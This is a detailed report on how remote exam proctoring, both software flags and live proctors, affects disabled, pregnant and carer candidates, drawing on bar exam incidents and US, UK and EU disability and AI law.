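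Software appears in Bergan's account only as a fear about later exams. Bergan has an eye condition that causes uncontrolled eye movement, and expected this to lead to flags in the bar exam. The trade magazine *Government Technology* ran the story under the title *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage*, with a summary line about AI systems flagging disabled students more often. A reader could easily conclude that an AI system had refused the breaks. Brown and colleagues may have encouraged this reading by telling the story under the heading "Automated Virtual Proctoring", although they mention human proctors there.

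*No Room for Flexibility* (Kilian, 2026) describes the Law School Admission Council's February 2026 announcement that it would stop offering the LSAT online from August. Kilian accepts that cheating is a real concern but worries about students who already face obstacles to law school. Testing at a centre doesn't guarantee breaks either, since a proctor there can also refuse one.

Live proctors can also cause harm by accident. The Georgetown Voice (2022), a student newspaper, interviewed a student called Tracy, who had concerns about access to online exams. During an exam at Tracy's previous college, a proctor took control of Tracy's computer and closed the proctoring software by mistake. Tracy couldn't work on the exam until the software reopened.

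### Bar candidates who could not leave the camera

Brianna Hill was 38 weeks pregnant when she took the Illinois bar exam from home on 5 and 6 October 2020. Each day had two 90-minute sections with a 30-minute break between them, and candidates had to stay in view of the camera during each section. Hill had emailed the examiners to ask for an accommodation, and they refused, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. In Good Morning America's *Woman finishes Illinois Bar exam while in labor*, she says she had asked to go to the bathroom and "they said I'd get flagged for cheating".

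About 45 minutes into the first section, Hill thought her waters might have broken. She stayed in her chair and kept writing. She told Above the Law, a legal news site, that she knew for certain only when she stood up at the end. During the break she called her midwives, who said she didn't need to come in yet, and she took the second section while having contractions. Her son was born just after 10 that night. She finished the exam the next day at a table attached to a hospital bed, and later passed.

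Hill never left the camera's view during a section, so the software had no absence to flag. The examiners' refusal and the threat of a flag kept her in the chair. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops bar exam questions, told the New York Times that the camera rule was meant to prevent cheating and that each jurisdiction decides on accommodations. The article contains no reply from the Illinois examiners. California takes a different approach and now accepts accommodation requests for pregnancy and other temporary conditions.

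Other candidates told similar stories that autumn. Some wore diapers or urinated in their seats, and one woman said she withdrew because she got her period during the exam. Elizabeth Gil, a Duke law graduate, decided to wait for an in-person exam because she feared being accused of cheating if she moved too much or went off screen. She also knew from experience that asking for accommodations was "extremely gruelling, exposing and expensive". The rules delayed her entry to the profession, but she would not appear in any count of flags or refused breaks.

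Three disabled graduates sued the State Bar of California before its October 2020 exam (*Gordon v. State Bar of California*). According to Brown and colleagues' summary of the complaint, one of the three needed unscheduled toilet breaks, which the rules for remote candidates didn't allow. Another couldn't look at a screen for long and needed the exam on paper. The graduates offered to film their workspace with a second device, explain each unscheduled break before taking it, and scan the bathroom with a webcam first. The State Bar insisted that they take the exam in person, despite the risk of COVID-19.

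According to the complaint, which gives only the graduates' side, they offered to accept more surveillance than other candidates had to. This suggests that the State Bar did not face a simple choice between breaks and security. Wichert (2020), in *Grads With Disabilities Left 'Forgotten' In Remote Bar Exams*, reported that limits on bathroom breaks and scratch paper were causing difficulties for disabled law graduates across the country.

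### The UK bar exams of August 2020

The most thorough investigation of a no-breaks rule comes from the UK. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, moved three exams online in August 2020 and hired the testing company Pearson VUE to run them. The Board later commissioned an independent review by Rebecca Huxley-Binns, a legal academic, and Sarabajaya Kumar, a social scientist and disability activist. They questioned both organisations, so their findings don't depend on one candidate's word.

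Legal Futures' *Review of Bar exam chaos points finger at BSB and Pearson VUE* describes the failure of the Bar Standards Board's plan for candidates who couldn't sit at a screen for up to three hours. The Board expected them to book places at test centres, and Pearson VUE had assured it that there would be enough. Social distancing then reduced the number of seats. Pearson VUE's booking system was "chaotic" and sent one candidate with reasonable adjustments from Belfast to London.

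Candidates who sat the exam at home couldn't leave their desks. Technical faults kept some there for four or five hours, according to Legal Cheek (2021), and some urinated in bottles and buckets. The Lawyer reports that such complaints were circulating on 12 August, the day of the first online exam. Two days later the Board responded by reminding students of its advice to go to the toilet as close to the start as possible.

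Disabled candidates with complex conditions often had little choice but to travel to a test centre during the pandemic, while nondisabled candidates could stay at home. The reviewers, quoted in the Law Gazette, wrote that disabled people felt the arrangements added to their existing disadvantage. They also found that nobody had settled whether the Board, the course providers or Pearson VUE was ultimately responsible for delivering adjustments.

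The Board's director general, Mark Neale, apologised for not providing a break, but argued that the missing break wouldn't have mattered if everyone who wanted a test centre had got one and all the exams had started on time. He is probably right about the candidates who used bottles and buckets. But under the original plan, disabled candidates would still have had to leave home to get a break, so he didn't answer the complaint about travel.

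Pearson VUE said it was "deeply sorry" for the stress candidates had experienced, and pointed to the pandemic's effect on its test centres. The reviewers said the company had responded with "surprise and denial" when they raised candidates' problems.

In its 2021 submission, *Management of the August Sittings of the Centralised Examinations*, the Open Knowledge Foundation thought the Board had been right to move the exams online, but traced the trouble to two early decisions, to keep the exams closed-book and to use remote proctoring. The Foundation argued that the Board needed to assess the risks to equality at the outset because it could not easily reverse either decision. An open-book exam would have weakened the case for requiring candidates to stay in their seats.

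The Board announced on 14 August 2020 that candidates had completed 97 per cent of the exams, but its later statement on the review put the figure at about 75 per cent (Bar Standards Board, 2021). The reviewers couldn't tell how many exams had run without incident because of the form in which Pearson VUE supplied its data.

### Students removed or flagged for enlarging text

Biometric Update's *Proctoring industry's big moment is really a big black eye* briefly summarises a New Yorker account of a student with poor eyesight who was shut out of a monitored test after she used a pinch gesture to enlarge the text. Someone later told her to use the proctoring company's own zoom command, but it didn't make the text big enough. Biometric Update doesn't say whether software or a live proctor removed her, or whether she had an approved accommodation, so her case can't be firmly classed as a software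 flag or a failed accommodation.

Populi, which sells administrative and course software to colleges, has an exam setting called Test Integrity. In a support request titled *Keyboard Shortcuts and Accessibility in Test Integrity Mode*, a user reports that when students with visual impairments press the usual keys to enlarge text in Chrome on a MacBook, Populi instead leaves full-screen mode and records an exit. If the student tries to return to full screen at once, the exam may freeze. The student then has to restart the browser and re-enter the exam, which can add further alerts.

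A user clearly describes how a student who only wanted bigger text could build up a record that looks like repeated attempts to leave the exam, and asks Populi to fix the fault. The user doesn't name a student who got into trouble, so the account isn't evidence that an instructor has accused anyone on that basis.

Two first-person accounts by students with low vision describe ways around such problems. In one, from the Perkins School for the Blind, a student opened an exam in Respondus's lockdown browser, found it inaccessible, and closed it without answering anything. The student wrote to the professor to explain exactly what was wrong, and took an accessible copy at the disability testing centre the next day. In the other, on the blog Veronica With Four Eyes, the writer's professor and disability office let her take exams on a tablet, where she could pinch to enlarge graphs, while the proctoring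 video ran on her computer.

The blogger had approval to use the same pinch gesture that got the New Yorker's student shut out. Her professor also chose not to lock the tablet to a single program, because she needed a calculator too. Both workarounds required a student who could diagnose the problem and a professor who replied quickly. The Perkins student would have had a harder time with a bar exam, which is held twice a year.

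Software errors can also take exam time away from students. NWPB's *Ensuring Equal Access Online* reports that ProctorU's software wrongly flagged a Washington State University student for having two exams open and made him start again. He lost 45 minutes. A restart like that could use up all the extra time a student receives as an accommodation.

### The claim about ADHD at Miami University

Truthout's *Surveillance Tech Is Wrongly Accusing Disabled Students of Cheating on Tests* reports that students at Miami University in Ohio found that Proctorio "would often accuse students with ADHD of cheating". This claim appears to come from a petition that contains no such finding. If true, it would be the clearest press report of software repeatedly flagging disabled students.

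Erik Johnson, a Miami University student, started *End Proctorio Use At Miami University* in September 2020 with several anonymous contributors. They argue that Proctorio tracks students' gaze and flags those who look away, and that this harms people with "ADHD-like symptoms". They don't describe a student with ADHD whom the software flagged. Vice reported that Johnson never had to use Proctorio himself. After he posted an analysis of Proctorio's code, the company blocked his IP address, and his professors made other arrangements.

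Johnson and his co-writers made a prediction, which Truthout reported as something that had happened. The prediction is sensible, since instructors can set Proctorio to count looking away. A University of Texas student with ADHD reported frequent flags, which is better evidence than the Miami story.

Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen, told Vice that teachers decide whether an abnormality amounts to cheating. The company says that claims it isn't inclusive "are not backed by research but are entirely derived from opinion". The petition did make its argument without data about flags, but the criticism isn't entirely opinion, because the manuals describe how looking away can raise a student's suspicion level.

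Miami University still provides Proctorio. Its staff page, *Proctorio*, recommends using the software only for high-stakes exams and only when necessary, and warns that no Proctorio report "unequivocally indicates academic misconduct". An instructor who followed this advice would not treat a flag on a student with ADHD as proof of cheating.

Julia Retter, a physics student at Illinois State University, made a similar claim, also about possible flags rather than actual ones. She told the radio station WGLT that Proctortrack, another monitoring product, could flag a student for cracking their knuckles, looking at the ceiling to focus or squeezing a stress ball.

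### California's February 2025 bar exam

The largest recent set of complaints concerns the exam that Meazure Learning, formerly ProctorU, ran for the State Bar of California in February 2025. Candidates could take it at home or at a test centre. Computers froze and crashed, and some people couldn't submit their answers. The State Bar adjusted the scores to allow for this, which raised the pass rate from about 36 per cent to about 65 per cent.

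*The February 2025 Bar Exam* (California State Auditor, 2026) shows that the State Bar was warned about the proctors before the exam. Many participants in a November 2024 trial run reported that Meazure Learning's proctors didn't understand the exam rules or enforced them inconsistently. The State Bar did not do enough to get the proctors better training, and about half of the February candidates who answered a survey reported similar problems. Proctors who don't know the ordinary rules are a particular risk for candidates whose accommodations are exceptions to those rules.

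Most of the public testimony describes failures that could have affected anyone. Andrea Lynch told a state senate committee about constant interruptions from proctors and a message saying her exam had been submitted before she had seen the final section, according to Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025). Others complained to the State Bar's trustees about proctors being rude and arguing with one another, according to ABA Journal's *Furious bar candidates square off with State Bar of California*.

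The best information about disabled candidates comes from the State Bar of California's *2026 Annual Report on Access Issues at Bar Exam Test Sites* (2026). Of the 4,231 people who completed the exam, 458 had accommodations. HumRRO, a research organisation, reviewed the 121 who did not pass by reading their messages to the State Bar, watching any recordings, and inviting them to an interview. It concluded that the "vast majority" had received their accommodations, apart from a possible loss of extra time because of the technical problems.

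That exception could be large, because extra time is such a common accommodation. A candidate with 50 per cent extra time gets 30 more minutes on a one-hour essay. If the software freezes for 20 minutes and the clock keeps running, the candidate loses two thirds of that extra time, even though the State Bar approved it and someone entered it correctly. A candidate without accommodations would lose the same 20 minutes, but none of that time was granted to make up for a disability.

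HumRRO's review also left out people who never finished. The State Bar had fully or partly approved accommodations for 594 applicants, of whom 458 (77 per cent) completed the exam. The completion rate was 88 per cent in July 2025 and 83 per cent in February 2026. At the 2026 rate, about 35 more people would have completed the February 2025 exam. Withdrawals are normal and vary from one exam to the next, so the lower rate is only weak evidence that the problems drove some disabled candidates away.

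State Bar spokesperson Rick Coca told Axios that the exam fell short of the State Bar's standards for fairness, accessibility and affordability. The State Bar agreed with all the auditor's recommendations. It also sued Meazure Learning in May 2025, alleging that the company had misrepresented how many remote candidates it could handle. The case was ongoing in June 2026. The auditor took no position on the lawsuit but found that the State Bar had hired the company without first defining what the exam required.

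For its next two exams, the State Bar counted the problems raised by candidates with accommodations. At least one problem was raised by 72 of 1,038 such candidates in July 2025 and by 62 of 559 in February 2026. Many of the problems were unrelated to an accommodation, such as requests for a different chair or better lighting. Problems with an approved accommodation numbered 20 in July (about 2 per 100 candidates with accommodations) and 28 in February (about 5 per 100). Noise and distraction were the most common problems.

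Almost all of these candidates sat the exam at sites such as hotels and convention centres, so holding exams in person doesn't remove the problem. The count can't be used to tell whether the remote exam was worse, because the State Bar left out February 2025, saying the problems then were so widespread and already well documented.

### Which needs the press notices

Cases like these show that failures happen, and sometimes at which step, but not how often. Nobody knows how many people took the LSAT through ProctorU and got their approved breaks, because those who did had no reason to contact a journalist.

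The published cases are also a skewed sample of the failures. Toilet breaks come up in Bergan's case, Hill's, the *Gordon* complaint and the UK exams, probably because any reader can see what is wrong when a candidate has to urinate in a bottle. The harm is less obvious when a student spends an hour suppressing tics and gets a lower mark, and the student may not know how much the effort affected the result.

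Bar exams also get a lot of attention, because thousands of law graduates take the same exam on the same days under a public body, and they know how to write a complaint. In California, the legislature also ordered an audit. A community college student who loses a break in a weekly quiz has none of these advantages, and the instructor may be the only person who hears about it.

We would expect to read more about proctors' refusals than about software flags, even if the flags did just as much harm. When a proctor refuses a break, the candidate knows at once and can describe it. A software flag goes into a report that the candidate may never see, and if it leads to an accusation, telling the press means disclosing both the accusation and the disability.

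Individual cases involving carers are the hardest to find. A rare example is the student in the New York Times interview that Kwapisz and colleagues cite, whose software flagged the noise of younger siblings. It isn't clear what the instructor did about the flag. The technology critic Chris Gilliard told the public broadcaster KQED that the software disadvantages students who share space with siblings, among others, but he was making a general argument. The UK reviewers found that the Bar Standards Board's equality assessment had ignored the effect of childcare, which was more likely to fall on women. A candidate who lost time to a crying child in August 2020 had no approved adjustment that the Board could have failed to provide, and so had less to cite in a complaint.

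## What the law requires and how it has been applied

No court in the United States or the UK appears to have decided whether a university discriminates when its proctoring software flags a student for behaviour caused by a disability. But general disability discrimination law is broad enough to apply, and courts have ruled on inaccessible exams, refused accommodations and room scans. Those rulings suggest which arguments would help a flagged student and which would probably fail.

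### Which American laws apply

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including almost every American college. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 covers state universities and state licensing boards, and Title III covers private universities and many testing companies.

Title III also has an exam provision, section 309, which covers anyone who offers an exam for admission, licensing or professional certification. The disability lawyer William Goren points out in *§309 contains a fundamental alteration defense* (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2025) that this includes public bodies that run licensing exams. A bar exam therefore falls under section 309, while a midterm in a history course falls mainly under Section 504 and the general duties in Title II or III.

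A university stays responsible when it hires a company to watch its exams, because Section 504 and Title II also cover what it does through contractors. The company's responsibility is less clear, because a business that only monitors an exam could argue that it doesn't "offer" one, and Proctorio, Honorlock and ExamSoft all leave the final decision to the customer. A flagged student's strongest claim is therefore against the university.

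### Applying the rules to a gaze flag

Suppose a student with nystagmus, which causes involuntary eye movements, takes a history midterm at a state university. The instructor has chosen a proctoring preset that tracks looking away, and the software flags the student 40 times.

Title II requires public bodies to make reasonable modifications to their policies, practices and procedures when necessary to avoid discrimination. Counting glances is a practice, and the instructor could modify it in a few minutes by disregarding the gaze flags on this student's recording. A student who asked for this change in advance, with evidence of the condition, would have a strong case.

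The Section 504 regulation on academic adjustments, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires a university to choose exam methods that "best ensure" that the result shows what the student achieved in the course and not the student's impaired "sensory, manual, or speaking skills". ILRU's *Public accommodations examinations and courses* sets out nearly the same rule for private licensing and admission exams. The private exam rule can also require changes to how an examiner runs the exam. The Justice Department's manual, which Corada's *III-4.6100 Examinations* reproduces, gives the example of someone whose impairment makes writing difficult and who may need more time or permission to type.

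The rule applies well if the student with nystagmus keeps pausing to steady their eyes on the screen and runs out of time, because the mark then partly measures their eyesight. If the student ignores the camera and the instructor dismisses all 40 flags, the mark is accurate and there is nothing for the rule to correct. Unlike nystagmus, ADHD doesn't obviously impair a sensory, manual or speaking skill, so a student with ADHD who looks at the ceiling to think would do better to rely on the modification duty.

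Where the exam rule does apply, it can be demanding. Stephanie Enyart, a law graduate who is legally blind, wanted to take the multistate parts of the bar exam on a laptop with a screen reader and magnifier. The National Conference of Bar Examiners offered her a human reader, large print and other aids that it considered reasonable. In *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners* (2011), the federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld orders allowing the laptop. The court reasoned that the regulation requires whatever will "best ensure" an accurate result, and that the examiners' alternatives did not meet that standard.

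Title II also forbids public bodies to use eligibility criteria that screen out disabled people, or tend to, unless the criteria are necessary. A gaze flag doesn't fit this rule neatly, since it doesn't keep anyone from starting the exam. But some live proctors end an exam when a student reaches a maximum number of flags, as happened to P17 in the interviews by Kwapisz and colleagues. Students must then keep their eyes still to finish, and that requirement is much easier to call a criterion that screens people out.

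Another clause in the Section 504 regulation may suit flags better. It forbids universities to impose "other rules" that limit disabled students' participation, such as bans on tape recorders in classrooms or guide dogs in buildings. Neither ban mentions disability, and neither does a gaze setting. Corada's *Academic adjustments* includes the Education Department's explanation of the clause, which responds to some universities' objection that professors might later want to copyright the lectures students recorded. The Department answered that the student could sign an agreement not to release the tape. By the same reasoning, a university worried about hidden notes could accept a narrower safeguard for the student with nystagmus, such as a short conversation about the answers after the exam.

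### The fundamental alteration defence

A university can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter the exam. The main recent ruling on this is *Albert v. Association of Certified Anti-Money Laundering Specialists*, which the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia decided in March 2025. A bank compliance officer with anxiety and learning disorders had asked to take a closed-book certification exam with the book open. According to Illinois Lawyer Now, the judges held that section 309 lets examiners refuse fundamental alterations, even though its text never mentions them. The section requires examiners to offer "such" exams accessibly, and the judges read that word to mean that the exam must remain the same with the accommodation. An open-book exam would have tested the ability to look things up, so the association could refuse.

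Ignoring a gaze flag is a much smaller change, because the student still has to answer from memory. The university might reply that in a closed-book exam at home, monitoring where students look is what stops them from consulting notes or books. This argument has some merit if the webcam is the only safeguard, and more as an objection to unwatched breaks, when a student could look something up. But the university would have to prove it, and the available evidence wouldn't help much. In the Twente experiment, Proctorio gave none of the six cheaters a high suspicion level.

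The judges in *Albert* also wrote that nobody would expect a flight school to let a blind applicant take the flying test on autopilot, because the test measures, among other things, the ability to see. Goren objects that it measures whether the candidate can fly safely, and that sight is only the means of doing so. The same distinction matters in proctoring. The student with nystagmus meets the essential requirement if it is to answer without help. If it is to keep looking at the screen, the student can't meet it, and the university could refuse any change.

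### New deadlines for accessible websites and apps

In April 2024 the Justice Department adopted a Title II rule that requires public bodies to make their web content and mobile apps accessible. Those with a population of 50,000 or more originally had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that date, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved their deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller bodies and special districts now have until 26 April 2028. State universities count their state's population, so the 2027 deadline normally applies to them.

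The rule also covers web content that a public body provides through a contractor, so it should help some students whose screen readers or keyboard shortcuts don't work with exam software. But it sets no standard for what software may infer from a student's face or movements, so a compliant product could still flag the student with nystagmus 40 times.

### Individual requests and rules for the whole class

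American disability law mostly works through individual requests, which college students have to make and document themselves. According to the ADA National Network's *Exams and Courses*, testing bodies may only ask for reasonable documentation, which reduces the paperwork, but candidates still have to make the request.

An instructor turns on flagging for the whole class, and the software applies it from the first minute, whether or not anyone has thought about disability. A student could in principle ask for an exemption beforehand, as they would ask for extra time. But students know in advance that they read slowly, while few know which movements their instructor's preset flags, or that it flags any. Students who have never registered with a disability office have no existing accommodation to add an exemption to.

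A university's lawyer could fairly argue that the law already covers flags. The duty to make modifications extends to practices, including software settings. The bans on criteria that screen out disabled people and on "other rules" apply whether or not a student has asked for anything. A person must decide whether a flag leads to a penalty, and before then the student can explain, disclose the disability and appeal. A university that punished the student with nystagmus after learning the cause of the flags would take a serious legal risk.

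This answer is convincing for a student whom the university formally accuses, though the student must disclose a disability to people who already suspect them of dishonesty. It does little for students who lose marks without being accused, because they have no decision to appeal. They may lose marks from suppressing tics, or because a high suspicion score makes the instructor distrust them.

Those students would have to challenge the setting itself by arguing that it has a disparate impact, meaning that it harms disabled people as a group even though it applies to everyone. Courts disagree on whether the law allows such claims, so a student's chances depend partly on the state. In *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019), the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee held that Section 504 doesn't allow them. In *Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2021),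 blind students had sued over inaccessible course software and other barriers, and the appeals court that had decided *Enyart* held that they could bring disparate-impact claims under both Section 504 and Title II.

Proving a claim would be difficult even in California. The student would need to show that the software flags disabled students more often than other students, and no published study appears to have shown this. A court could order the university to hand over the data needed to compare the two groups, but only if someone pays for a lawsuit that reaches that stage.

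A student who sues is also likely to recover little money. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that people who sue under Section 504 cannot recover damages for emotional distress, and private lawsuits under Title III generally lead to court orders and legal fees, not damages. When the instructor has dismissed every flag, distress may be the student's main harm. The small awards may be why so few cases reach a judge.

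### Rulings, complaints and settlements

The closest case is probably *Gordon v. State Bar of California*, in which three disabled graduates challenged the rules for the remote bar exam of October 2020. The State Bar had offered them in-person testing with accommodations, and shortly before the exam a federal judge declined to order it to let them test at home under modified rules. The software had not yet flagged anyone, and the ruling was preliminary, so it didn't settle whether the camera rules were lawful.

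Students can also complain to the US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces Section 504. Its published letters do not appear to include a decision on proctoring flags. They mostly concern accommodations that a student had requested or a university had approved. The office's 2019 letter to Rutgers concerns a student who alleged that staff had not given him his approved extra time in a final exam. In another case, a student at New England Law in Boston alleged that the school never provided an adjustment it had approved. The school offered to settle before the office had finished investigating, and the office closed the case with an agreement on what the school would do.

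Cases like these are straightforward to investigate because there is an approval on file and a record of what happened. A student with no accommodation who was flagged for rocking in the chair would have no approval or record to point to.

Individual complaints can still lead to general changes. *DOJ Settles with Louisiana Tech over ADA Violations* (Meyer, 2013) describes a settlement between the Justice Department and Louisiana Tech University over an online homework and assessment tool. The university paid the student who had complained $23,543 and agreed to train its instructors and administrators. It also agreed to bring learning technology and course content introduced since January 2010 up to a published accessibility standard by December 2014. The case did not involve proctoring, but a similar settlement could require a university to check its flag settings for every disabled student,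 registered or not.

### What the room-scan case decided

Aaron Ogletree, a student at Cleveland State University in Ohio, sued after a proctor asked him to scan his bedroom with his webcam before an exam. He relied on the Fourth Amendment, not disability law. The amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, so it applies to state universities but not private ones. The 2022 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, did not ban room scans, though it is often described that way.

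The judge ruled in August 2022 that the scan was an unreasonable search. According to the *Big Update* in The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating, the order that followed in December protects only Ogletree, and the university can still scan his room if he consents or if it has offered him a reasonable alternative. The newsletter suggests that a university with a consistent policy of scanning every student might have won. Both sides appealed, and the docket on PacerMonitor shows that the appeals ended on 4 December 2023. They don't appear to have produced a ruling on the constitutional question, and a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

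The decision helps disabled students who would rather not film medication or equipment in their rooms. Ogletree's own room contained medications. But Robinson, in a commentary for the legal site JD Supra, notes that the court left open the use of methods it considered less intrusive, including AI that detects suspicious movements. For a student with tics, a one-minute room scan may be far easier to bear than software that monitors movement for the whole exam.

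### The EU's rules for proctoring software

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the companies that sell proctoring software and the universities that use it. Its list of "high-risk" systems includes AI that monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) applies this category to online and in-person exams, whether the software works live or on recordings, but not to plagiarism checks on homework. The Commission also warns that badly designed AI in education can perpetuate discrimination, including against disabled people.

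High-risk software stays legal, but the company that makes it must manage its risks, check its data for bias, design it so that a person can oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions, including, where appropriate, its accuracy for particular groups of people. The accuracy requirement could lead companies to publish the error rates that the manuals for the large products now leave out. How much it helps disabled students will depend largely on whether regulators treat students with eye conditions, tics or ADHD as groups for which a company has to test its software.

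These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* summarises. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for education and the other uses on the list. A grace period for systems already on the market could also matter a great deal here, because the large proctoring products have been on sale for years.

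One example in the draft guidelines is worrying for disabled students. A human proctor notices a student "consistently looking away from the screen" or typing oddly, and uses AI trained on known cheating to confirm or dispel the suspicion. The AI then classifies the behaviour as consistent with cheating, and the proctor may start a formal investigation. The European Commission treats this system as exempt from the high-risk rules, reasoning that it only improves on something a person has already done.

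The proctor would misread the eye movements of the student with nystagmus as cheating, and software trained to recognise cheating by similar patterns could easily flag them too. The proctor would then have what looks like independent support for a mistake. A person reviewing the AI's report would probably not correct it, since Duolingo's proctors often upheld planted false alerts.

The example also seems to conflict with another passage in the same draft. Systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, always count as high-risk and can't use the exemption. Analysing a student's typing and mouse movements for signs of misconduct looks a lot like profiling. The Commission could still change the example. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned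 to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

### Eye tracking and the ban on inferring emotions

The AI Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban has applied since February 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a university may use eye tracking in an online exam to see where a student looks, for example to detect unauthorised material, but not if the system also detects emotions such as anxiety.

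The guidelines also treat software that infers students' interest or attention as prohibited. A program may therefore report that a student with ADHD looked away for 12 per cent of the exam, but not that the student was inattentive. The prohibition gives anxious students little protection, because software may still flag the shifting and glancing that anxiety causes as long as it doesn't infer the anxiety.

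*Teaching without emotions*, an article on an AI law blog, argues for a wider reading in which the ban covers intentions as well as emotions, so it could apply to software that uses eye movements to infer that a student intends to break the rules. The European Commission's guidelines partly support this reading. They interpret "emotions or intentions" broadly, and they allow software to detect a gesture or movement only if it doesn't go on to infer an emotion or intention from it. But their example of permitted eye tracking is meant to catch cheating, so a court would have to set that example aside to ban gaze flags. A court could do this because the guidelines don't bind it. The argument seems stronger against a suspicion score, which comes closer to a judgement about what the student intended.

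Until the high-risk rules apply, ordinary discrimination law remains the main way to challenge proctoring software in the EU. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained of race discrimination because Proctorio had trouble detecting her face. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the university had done so. A disabled student might also establish a presumption of discrimination, which would help a student who can't see the university's data. But the university could then use that data to defend itself, as it did against Pocornie.

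### The UK's duty to plan ahead

British law comes closer than American law to regulating flags before anyone complains. The Equality Act 2010 requires a university to make reasonable adjustments when one of its practices puts disabled students at a substantial disadvantage. A university's duty is anticipatory, so it must consider disabled students in general and can't wait for one to come forward. It should therefore check whom a gaze setting would disadvantage before turning it on for everyone.

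In *University of Bristol v Abrahart* (2024), the High Court upheld a ruling that the university had failed to make reasonable adjustments for Natasha Abrahart, a physics student with social anxiety disorder, and had discriminated against her. She died by suicide in 2018 after a series of oral assessments that she found extremely difficult. Universities don't have to adjust a "competence standard", meaning the level of knowledge or skill a student has to show. But the oral assessments were largely a method of testing physics, so the university did have to adjust them. Requiring students to face a webcam during an exam is even more clearly part of the method.

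The Act also forbids treating someone unfavourably because of something that arises from a disability, such as looking away because of nystagmus, unless the treatment is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. This protection doesn't apply if the university didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have known, so a student accused over a flag should disclose the condition as early as possible.

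Bodies that award professional qualifications, such as the Bar Standards Board, come under the part of the Act that deals with work, where the duty concerns a particular candidate and depends on what the body knew or should have known. The bar candidates of August 2020 may therefore have had weaker rights than they had as students a few months earlier. Public bodies have a separate duty to consider equality when they make policy, but people can generally enforce it only by asking a court to review the policy, which rarely helps someone who is about to sit an exam.

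Students in England and Wales who have completed their university's complaints process can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, an ombudsman. It does not appear to have published a decision on whether a proctoring flag discriminated against a disabled student.

### Pregnant and breastfeeding students, and carers

Pregnancy is not in itself a disability under American law, although complications such as gestational diabetes can be. Pregnant students rely mainly on Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Education Department adopted a rule that would have required colleges to make reasonable modifications for pregnant students and provide a space for expressing milk, but a federal judge struck down the whole rule in January 2025. The older regulation is in force again, and it broadly requires colleges to treat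 pregnancy like any other temporary disability in the services they offer students. What a pregnant student can ask for in a proctored exam may therefore depend on what the college offers students with temporary disabilities such as a broken wrist.

The case that best shows how differently disability and breastfeeding are treated in testing predates webcam proctoring. Sophie Currier, a medical student in Massachusetts, had ADHD and dyslexia, and she got extra time on a licensing exam through an established process at the National Board of Medical Examiners. She was also breastfeeding, but the board refused her more break time to express milk, and that dispute took years of litigation. In 2012 the state's highest court allowed her claims of sex discrimination under state law to go ahead.

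Under British law, a university may not treat a student unfavourably because of pregnancy, or because of breastfeeding within 26 weeks of the birth. The duty to make reasonable adjustments covers only disability, however, so a breastfeeding student can challenge a refusal or a penalty but, unlike a disabled student, has no right to require the university to plan ahead for her.

The ADA forbids discrimination against people because of their relationship with a disabled person, but this protection generally doesn't entitle carers to a change in the rules. A student who leaves the camera's view to help a disabled parent would therefore struggle to use it. Title IX forbids colleges to treat mothers and fathers differently, but software that flags a child's voice does so for both.

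A British parent can also argue that a no-interruptions rule may disadvantage women as a group, because they do more of the childcare. The university would then have to show that the rule is a proportionate way of protecting the exam. Since 2024, a father who suffers the same disadvantage can bring this claim too. Establishing the point would still take a legal case, and most parents will depend on their instructor, who could settle the matter by email if sympathetic.

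## How approved accommodations are lost between the disability office and the software

A disability office usually notifies the instructor of an approved accommodation by letter or email. Universities' set-up guides for instructors show how many people and systems then have to act on that notice.

A hypothetical student has diabetes that has damaged her eyesight. She has a letter approving two ten-minute breaks, medication on the desk and a screen magnifier. She is taking a midterm at home, and her instructor uses Honorlock.

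### From the disability office to the instructor

The letter lists what the student may do, but probably not which software settings get in the way. The University of Wisconsin–Madison tells instructors to read about Honorlock's known limitations, enter the accommodations or arrange a bypass, discuss the plan with the student, write it down, and extend the time. An instructor who only extended the time, the most familiar of these steps, would provide none of the accommodations in this student's letter.

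Some conflicts come from the instructor's own exam rules. Wisconsin–Madison points out that an instruction to clear the desk conflicts with approval for food, drink, medication or a medical device. It asks instructors to record each conflict in an email so that students know what they are allowed to do. Students can also show the email if anyone questions them later. But the instructor might not send it to a live proctor or to a teaching assistant who reviews the flags.

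An accommodation that lists only "breaks" also leaves more undecided online than in a supervised room, where a member of staff sees the student leave and come back. Online, someone has to decide whether the student may leave the camera's view, for how long, and whether the exam clock stops. UMass Dartmouth encourages instructors to write down how long and how often students may be away, so that Honorlock's proctors can give specific instructions. Without those details, the proctor has to guess whether an eight-minute break is too long.

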